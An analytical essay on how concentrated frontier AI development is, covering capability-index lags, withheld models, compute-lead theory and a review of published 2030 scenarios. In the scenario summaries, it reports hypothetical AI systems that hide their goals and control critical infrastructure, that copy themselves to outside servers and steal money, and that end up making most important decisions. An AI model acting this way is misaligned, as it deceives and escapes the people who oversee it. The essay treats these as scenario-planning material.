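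The gap has not changed much over time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. Open-weight developers have therefore roughly matched the frontier's fast pace but have not narrowed the gap.

### China and Europe

Every model to reach the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3 trailed by four months at release, the bottom of that range. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the Chinese lag also partly measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

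Developers' own estimates can put their models closer to the frontier than Epoch AI's scores do. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind when it launched in April 2026. Epoch AI's scores put it more than eight months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores slightly higher. V4-Pro may be better at the reasoning tests DeepSeek used than at the wider range of tasks in Epoch AI's index. The version DeepSeek released in August 2026 was about six months behind.

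Negele and colleagues put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, in a report that used sources up to November 2025. That fits Epoch AI's scores, which put the French model Mistral Medium 3 about eight months behind when it came out in May 2025. But Mistral Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind in April 2026. Even if its true score is at the top of the 90 per cent range, OpenAI had passed that level a year earlier. The European lag appears to have grown, though one model is weak evidence about a continent, and Mistral could have a stronger one that Epoch AI has not scored.

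These comparisons depend on who owns each developer. Epoch AI counts Google DeepMind's models as American, which makes sense when the question is control, because Google allocates the London lab's chips. Counting by location alone could give Europe partial credit for both periods when Google led.

Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Negele and colleagues. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while the five largest American owners had over 70 per cent. Although China and Europe had similar shares by these measures, the best Chinese developers were months behind the frontier and the best-known European developer was more than a year behind.

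The comparison between Europe and China shows that a country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how close its developers are to the frontier. It could also mean that national shares of compute matter less than talent and methods, but the two shares measure different things. The European figure covers chips located in Europe, whoever owns them, and some may serve American companies. The Chinese figure covers chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out those they rented abroad. Chinese developers may also have learned more from the outputs of American models than European developers did.

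Negele and colleagues think Europe risks having to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically, though Chinese open-weight models make that dependence less rigid.

### Models that developers hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme had been using the model to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Other AI tools may account for part of that rise, but it suggests that a model most people could not use was already having a large effect.

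In Epoch AI's September index data, OpenAI led without a break from December 2025 until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. The data include no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have had the stronger model for some of that time without the public ranking showing it.

A developer can also release a model but restrict one of its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but gave only a small group access to its full cyber capabilities. A general ranking can be accurate about such a model's capabilities but misleading about who benefits from them. For example, two companies may both subscribe to Astra while only one has permission to use it to look for weaknesses in its own software.

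There are good safety reasons to limit access to a tool that finds vulnerabilities, since it is as useful to attackers as to the people fixing them. But these limits also give the developer a great deal of power, because it chooses which organisations can fix their systems first. The others have to wait for a public release or for a competitor to catch up.

Unreleased models can also make the lag between leaders and followers look shorter than it is. If a leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, while a follower releases its models at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. The distortion disappears if both wait equally long, but a developer trying to catch up has more reason to release quickly. METR found faster progress at Anthropic when it included unreleased models, which also suggests that public scores understate the leaders' advantage.

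### When a lead in compute lasts

Even with perfect data, two analysts could disagree about whether followers are catching up because they measure capability differently. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training each year with a follower whose budget stays the same. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. If they start with effective compute $C_0$, then after $t$ years they have

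$$C_{\text{follower}} = C_0\,(g_a g_h)^t, \qquad C_{\text{leader}} = C_0\,(g_i\, g_a g_h)^t$$

where $g_a$ is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, $g_h$ is the gain from cheaper hardware, and $g_i$ is the growth in the leader's investment.

The leader's advantage in performance may stay limited even as its advantage in compute grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to the maximum. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, assuming it grows fairly smoothly. Squaring compute, $C$, from $10^{25}$ to $10^{50}$ operations raises $\log\log C$ by only 0.69 with natural logarithms.

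In an example with invented numbers, the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold, and every ninefold increase halves a model's errors. Both start by failing 20 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour. If the risk of failure is the same in each hour of a longer task, a model's success rate on one-hour tasks determines the length of task it can complete in half its attempts.

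| Years | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success | Leader's task length at 50 per cent success | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 | 98.8% | 95% | 55 hours | 14 hours |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 887 hours | 55 hours |

The gap in success rates peaks at five percentage points after two years and falls to about one point after eight. Over the same eight years, the leader goes from handling tasks of the same length as the follower to handling tasks 16 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar contrast from METR's data on real models. They also calculate that, under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula, halving errors takes about 90 times as much compute. The changes in the table would then take about twice as long.

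The right measure depends on what people want from the model. A programmer who checks the code every hour will eventually find little difference between the two developers' models, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will keep noticing a difference. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps someone who has to beat another program.

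Chip controls can only delay a dangerous ability that needs a fixed level of skill. But when two countries' systems compete directly, for example in attacking and defending computer networks, the country with more compute may keep its advantage. A contract that goes to the best model also rewards the leader in full, even when the runner-up is almost as good.

The theory is of little use for predicting the next few years, because a gap that eventually closes can widen first and may last long enough for a leader to use its advantage. The model also assumes that followers get every improvement in algorithms. Secret methods would slow them down, although Fogelson and colleagues point out that followers would still catch up on meek measures as long as some progress reached them. The leader can keep increasing its spending only while its revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

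Real followers also don't have fixed budgets. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a follower that never spent more would fall further behind every year. Open-weight developers have instead stayed seven or eight points behind. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times as much effective compute adds about 6.5 points, so an eight-point gap is equivalent to the leader having about 3.4 times as much effective compute as the follower. Followers must therefore have been increasing their effective compute nearly as fast as the leaders.

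### A small group with rapid turnover

Public evidence suggests that a few companies, rather than one, hold frontier capabilities. The lead has passed among only three companies since 2023. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after it took the lead, customers could still use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower. Frontier abilities spread widely about half a year after they first appear. For specialised abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, the group with access may be much smaller for a while.

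A single company in this group has limited control over how fast the frontier moves. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by about three weeks of progress, so Anthropic could have lost first place by pausing for longer than that. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped in August, Moonshot and Google would have needed to gain about five points to catch up, which takes four to five months at the frontier's usual rate. The two leaders could gain some time by agreeing to pause, but they would soon need the next six developers, three of them Chinese, to join them.

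Frontier capabilities are much more concentrated by country. All 17 leading models came from companies under American law, so the US government can restrict every developer that has recently led. In June 2026 it restricted only Anthropic. If it had barred foreigners from all American models, the best alternative at the time would have been Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored nine points below Fable 5. Foreign users would have lost between seven and eight months of progress.

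## What published scenarios say about who gains control

A few American companies lead AI development in 2026. In *The dynamic forces shaping AI*, Beau Cronin (2016) described a similar future, but he expected data to be the cause. Later scenario writers have mostly pointed to compute instead. Some of them infer who would gain control from which inputs are scarce, while others start by assuming who has control and work out the consequences.

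### Beau Cronin's three futures

Cronin thought data was the hardest input to obtain. Collecting enough of it could take money and a market position that only the largest organisations had, and they guarded their most valuable datasets closely. Talent was the second hardest, because few people could use the best methods fluently and even fewer could improve them. Compute and algorithms were easy to get. Anyone could download the leading software, and an ordinary cloud machine costing about $1 an hour would have been near the top of the world supercomputer rankings in the early 1990s.

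He ranked the four inputs by scarcity rather than importance, since he considered them all necessary. He also expected the ranking to change, because it had changed before. Around 2000, developers knew they needed data but did not realise how much. Many relied on secret algorithms to stand out, although these were often less of an advantage than they believed.

In the first of Cronin's three futures, large, high-quality datasets remain decisive. Almost everyone can use AI for free, but only rich organisations build it, and it reflects their interests. Cronin quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who expected "an oligarchy of two or three" commercial AI services because more users provide more data, which improves a service and attracts still more users.

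In the second future, technical or political changes give many more organisations access to the data. The best researchers no longer have to join one of a few companies to use it, so talent spreads too. A wider range of people can then build powerful AI that reflects their interests.

In the third scenario, anyone can get data, compute and untrained software off the shelf, but AI systems have to learn from human teachers. A few people are much better teachers than everyone else, and developers compete to hire them. Cronin admitted that this seemed far-fetched, but thought the real situation in 2030 might be just as strange.

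### How the three futures compare with 2026

The first future was largely right about the outcome. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led Epoch AI's capability index since 2023, and hundreds of millions of people use services run by companies they have no say in. Kelly's "two or three" looks too low if the count includes the six developers that were four to six months behind the leaders in September 2026.

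Compute contributed much more to this dominance than Cronin expected. A frontier training run uses $500 million of computing, which would pay for half a billion hours on his $1-an-hour machine. Data still matters, but any developer can download most of the general text that language models learn from.

In that respect, the second future also partly came true. It did not bring the open competition that Cronin associated with it, because in his account that competition depended on compute remaining a cheap commodity.

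As in the third future, some people have become extremely valuable. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. But these researchers build AI systems, and some of their peers elsewhere changed jobs partly to get more chips. The specialists who write problems and marking schemes for models are closer to Cronin's teachers. Developers can hire them in large numbers, so few of them have much bargaining power.

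Cronin listed new chip designs among the forces that could raise the cost of AI until computing power was no longer cheap. His essay opens with *Counting Heads*, a novel by David Marusek in which an AI's intelligence depends on how much costly "neural paste" it runs on. In the novel, only government agencies, workers' guilds and the companies of the super-rich can sponsor the most powerful AIs. Data and skilled people are fairly easy to find there, and algorithms are so common that they are hardly worth mentioning.

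The novel fits 2026 better than any of Cronin's own futures. He described compute as cheap or easy to buy in two of them, and gave new hardware only a secondary role in the first. All three futures fall within just four of the 16 combinations of scarce and abundant inputs, those where compute and algorithms are both abundant. None of them covers the other twelve, which include the world of the novel.

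Cronin said he had room for only a few of the many possible futures, so he was not claiming that compute could never become scarce. But based on his analysis, he advised readers who disliked the prospect of large companies dominating to look at data and talent rather than algorithms or hardware.

That advice seems sensible in all three futures, so anyone who tested it against them would have thought it robust. A government that followed it might have opened up public datasets and trained more researchers, but its start-ups would still have been short of chips.

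The trend that undid the advice had already begun. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2010. Over the ten years after Cronin's essay, growth at that rate multiplies compute by

$$5^{10} \approx 10 \text{ million}$$

Researchers published this estimate years later, so he could not have looked it up. But he could have written a fourth scenario, in which chips became expensive, because that possibility was on his own list.

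A policy that works in every scenario in a set is robust only to the things that differ between those scenarios. Planners can look for this weakness by listing the assumptions their scenarios share and then writing another scenario that changes the most doubtful one.

### The five AI 2030 scenarios

On the Government Office for Science's scale for "distribution and model access", a score of 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models are far better than open-weight ones, and the public has limited access to the best systems. A score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete to develop frontier models, which everyone can afford.

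Slow Burn scores 3. Progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of existing model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. A fall in AI investment ruins many start-ups, while the large technology companies survive. The United States keeps a narrow lead, but developers now compete mainly on price and products. This suits China, which has more energy and manufacturing capacity, so nobody has firm control. According to an annex to the report, the Government Office for Science raised the score from 1 to 2, but the main text and the chart in the web version both give 3.

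Open Frontier has the same level of capability but scores 5, the highest possible score. Export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of chips, and businesses switch to open-weight models that need less compute. The leading companies lose value, and American, European and Chinese developers compete. Power is still far from equal. Chinese models become the default outside the United States and Europe, so China sets the standards in most regions and other countries depend on it for their security.

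AI is considerably more capable in Augmented Growth, which also scores 3. Compute and high-quality data limit further progress, and demand for AI grows faster than electricity grids and data centres can expand. Several American companies build the leading models. The US government influences what they develop and how people use it, but does not take full ownership.

Transformation Economy scores 1. In this scenario, only two companies, both American, have the capital and compute to train leading models. They also own large private datasets and control many of the routes by which AI reaches customers. Some competitors collapse, others retreat into niche products, and open-weight models fall about 18 months behind.

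In Take-Off, which scores 2, AI systems automate AI research and progress becomes much faster. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government. The partnership gives America's closest intelligence allies limited access after several months, and the public gets access several months later. Compute limits some uses of AI, and companies spend heavily on data for the tasks AI still cannot do. The partnership is formally in charge, but the leading AI system has concealed goals and controls critical infrastructure, so people may no longer have the final say.

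The office gives its scenarios no probabilities, but it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. That fits the low scores of Transformation Economy and Take-Off much better than Open Frontier's score of 5.

### Why scarce compute can have opposite effects

Compute is scarce in both the Open Frontier and Transformation Economy scenarios, yet they have the highest and lowest scores for distribution. According to the Government Office for Science, expensive hardware can leave frontier development to a few rich companies, but a shortage severe enough to stall the leaders can give open-weight developers time to catch up.

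A compute shortage concentrates control when it hits smaller developers hardest. In 2026, rising compute rents and large deposits hurt start-ups most, while the biggest developers signed contracts for more chips. But a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off new chips for everyone, including the biggest developers.

Even then, the leaders would have access to most existing chips and could stay ahead for some time. Open Frontier therefore also depends on customers accepting slightly worse models. The office assumes that they will, and that proprietary models are unnecessary for most uses. If customers kept paying more for the best model, its developer could outbid others for the remaining chips, and the shortage might concentrate control.

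The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and nearly the same limits on compute and data, but Augmented Growth scores 3 for distribution and Transformation Economy scores 1. The inputs alone cannot explain this difference. The office treats distribution as a separate uncertainty and combines it with the others, so its scenarios show which outcomes could plausibly occur together but are weaker evidence of what causes them.

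The score is also an imperfect measure of control. Take-Off scores higher than Transformation Economy, even though one partnership controls the best American models in Take-Off and two companies control them in Transformation Economy. Presumably the office gave Take-Off some credit because China is close behind and the public gets affordable models after about six months. But access to those models would not let the public decide what the partnership builds next.

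A six-month lag could also be enormous in Take-Off. If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, people outside the partnership would effectively be five years behind. The office notes that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow.

### Will data become a source of power?

In its outlook for the Slow Burn scenario after 2030, the Government Office for Science expects control of high-quality data to become a key source of economic and geopolitical power. In an annex, it says this is already happening. It argues that as developers use up public text, they will depend more on specialised records, particularly from healthcare, science and public administration.

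The claim is most convincing in a future like Slow Burn, where developers earn their money from products for particular industries. It is less convincing for general frontier models, which do not depend on such records.

In the office's faster scenarios, rich developers seem to gain more from data than its original owners do. The two leading companies in Transformation Economy already own large datasets. Companies in Take-Off spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while solving problems that AI can't solve. The original owners have much less power if a developer can pay for a substitute.

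The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, but it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three that fit this assumption. That excluded Slow Burn, the scenario in which the office most directly links data to future power. This link matters to a department that oversees a health service. By treating AI capability as fixed, the department could have missed some of its own bargaining power, much as Cronin missed the power of chip owners by fixing a variable.

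### The missing researchers

The Government Office for Science lists 28 factors under its six uncertainties. Compute, data, algorithmic efficiency and capital are among them, but the supply of people who can build frontier models is not. The office mentions talent only in passing, for example when it says that only American and Chinese labs have the funds, talent, power and infrastructure to achieve artificial general intelligence within five years. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs at least as well as people across most cognitive tasks.

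This makes the five scenarios a poor test of some policies, such as a new visa for AI researchers intended to give Britain more influence. They differ in how many jobs AI replaces, but they do not systematically vary how many frontier researchers there are, where they work or how easily they can leave.

The omission matters in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where AI speeds up research without fully automating it. It would matter little if AI did nearly all the research. The office suggests that further breakthroughs in Slow Burn may require fundamentally new model designs. A few inventive researchers could then be extremely valuable, and the country or company that employed them might overtake the leaders.

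### The Centre for Future Generations' branching stories

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* start from two main uncertainties: whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Because dominance by one actor is a starting assumption in some scenarios, the number of scenarios that include it is not evidence that it is likely.

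The centre does not state where each scenario falls on these two scales, and some are hard to place. In Big AI, for example, five American companies dominate, which is neither a single actor nor open competition. But the centre lists the assumptions behind every scenario and gives each two endings. Comparing a scenario's two endings shows more about causes than comparing whole scenarios, because the two endings start from the same situation.

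The Big AI scenario has the clearest link between an input and control. The centre assumes that access to compute becomes the main factor in AI capability and that the United States controls the most important parts of the chip supply chain. In the scenario, American companies pull ahead and Chinese developers fall more than a year behind, a larger gap than the four to seven months that Epoch AI's 2026 comparisons suggest.

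In one ending, the United States in effect bans the open release of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A European company trains a competitive model on a new European cluster, and customers who dislike the American companies can switch to it. In the other, the US government stops cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, even abroad, and threatens tighter chip controls against those who disobey. European businesses have no good alternative, so the American companies can pressure the European Union by threatening to leave. Much of the difference between the endings therefore comes from whether Europe has computing power that the US government cannot easily restrict.

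In Plateau, training data is the main limit. Developers use up the best text on the internet, synthetic data is expensive and ineffective, and investors lose interest. Smaller models that people can run on their own devices become more important. One company then tries a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In the first ending, the gains are modest. In the second, the run succeeds, but rivals hire away the company's researchers and learn its methods, and an open-weight developer matches its model four months later. Because researchers can change employers, the breakthrough does not give the company lasting control.

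Talent also matters in the centre's Arms race scenario. China steals the weights of American models and catches up in 2027, but it struggles to run them efficiently on its own hardware. It falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks tacit technical knowledge. The US and Chinese governments each bring their leading developers into a state project, so governments take over the decisions from companies.

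In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000. Governments respond by cooperating. In one ending, they create a licensing system for advanced AI and put inspectors in the companies. A few licensed developers do very well, and rivals can't use spare compute to make up for not having a licence. But the countries in the treaty decide how capable the licensed developers' models may become.

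The centre's version of Take-off begins with companies using AI to speed up their own research. By mid-2026 in the story, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic development, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the overall speed-up to about 1.5 times. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times.

One American company later keeps its best model for internal use, and a Chinese competitor publishes powerful models partly to prevent American dominance. Publishing the models limits any single company's power but also gives terrorists and criminals access to them. Sharing models between companies does not keep people in charge, and by the end AI systems make most important decisions themselves.

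### Starting with the number of developers

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, takes the number of leading developers as given. Its scenarios come from a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa attended by about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. They use three variables: how fast AI improves, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are.

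In two of the resulting scenarios, people can still control superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. At least two such systems exist in Hypercompetition, and only one exists in Hyperpower. The main danger in Hypercompetition is a war fought at the speed of AI, while in Hyperpower it is worldwide tyranny.

The comparison helps governments prepare for both dangers, since competition alone would not make the world safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms-control agreements and safeguards against any company, leader or country using AI to seize power. But the three variables do not include compute, data, algorithms or talent, so the comparison does not show whether chip controls would lead to one superintelligence or several. That would require a separate explanation of how those inputs affect the number of developers.

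### Conditions and early signs

The table combines these scenarios. The conditions, scarce inputs and holders of control come from the scenarios unless marked "inferred". All the early signs are inferred from the stories, because the writers do not present them as tests.

| Condition | Scarce input | Likely holder of control | Early sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets stay decisive (Cronin's first future) | Data and talent | A few rich companies | Newcomers with plenty of chips still cannot match the leaders |
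| Data opens up and compute stays cheap (Cronin's second future) | None in the long run (inferred) | Many organisations | A small developer reaches the frontier using public data |
| AI needs gifted human teachers (Cronin's third future) | Talent | The best teachers (inferred) | Developers compete harder for individual teachers than for chips |
| Progress slows and products matter more (Slow Burn) | Compute and specialised data | No one firmly; later, owners of high-quality data | Developers pay for exclusive access to health or government records |
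| Conflict cuts the chip supply (Open Frontier) | Compute, including for the leaders | Many developers, with China strongest in most regions | Open-weight models catch up while chip prices rise |
| Progress continues and several companies keep up (Augmented Growth) | Compute and high-quality data | Several US companies, under government influence | Officials attach conditions to more model releases |
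| Only a few companies can afford the frontier (Transformation Economy and Big AI) | Compute | Two to five US companies | Open-weight models fall further behind and rivals stop training frontier models |
| Data runs out and investment falls (Plateau) | Data | Many smaller developers (inferred) | Much larger training runs bring only small gains |
| Governments compete for military advantage (Arms race) | Compute | The US and Chinese governments | Rival companies pool their research and prominent researchers stop publishing |
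| Governments license advanced AI (Diplomacy) | Permission rather than one of the four inputs (inferred) | Treaty countries and licensed companies | Countries agree on a binding limit with inspections |
| AI automates AI research (both take-off scenarios) | Compute, at least at first (partly inferred) | Leading companies and their governments, then possibly AI systems | Developers use their best models internally for longer before release |
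| People can control superintelligence (Hypercompetition and Hyperpower) | None specified in the variables | Several developers or one, by assumption | The gap between the top two developers closes or keeps growing |

Compute appears more often than any other input, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the scenarios are not independent judgements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised both the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations. The centre also thanks Cass-Beggs, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. People who read and advise one another may share blind spots. In 2016, Cronin described it as conventional wisdom that data was the most defensible input.

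By late 2026, several of the signs had appeared, but they fit different scenarios. The US government had obtained promises from Anthropic about future models, as one might expect in Augmented Growth. Leading developers were also using some models internally or with selected partners before any public release, which fits the take-off scenarios. Neither sign is decisive, because a government or company could do these things for ordinary safety reasons.

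The open-weight lag is probably the most useful sign for telling apart the two effects of scarce compute. In early 2026 the lag was about six months, and the average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was eight points. In Transformation Economy the lag grows to 18 months, which would be about 21 points at the recent rate of progress. In Open Frontier it shrinks.

Open-weight models could also fall further behind the frontier because developers stop publishing their best weights, as they do in Take-Off, even if they have all the chips they need. Forecasters would therefore need to check whether the same developers' closed models were falling behind. If those models kept up, the longer lag would be due to developers withholding models rather than lacking compute.
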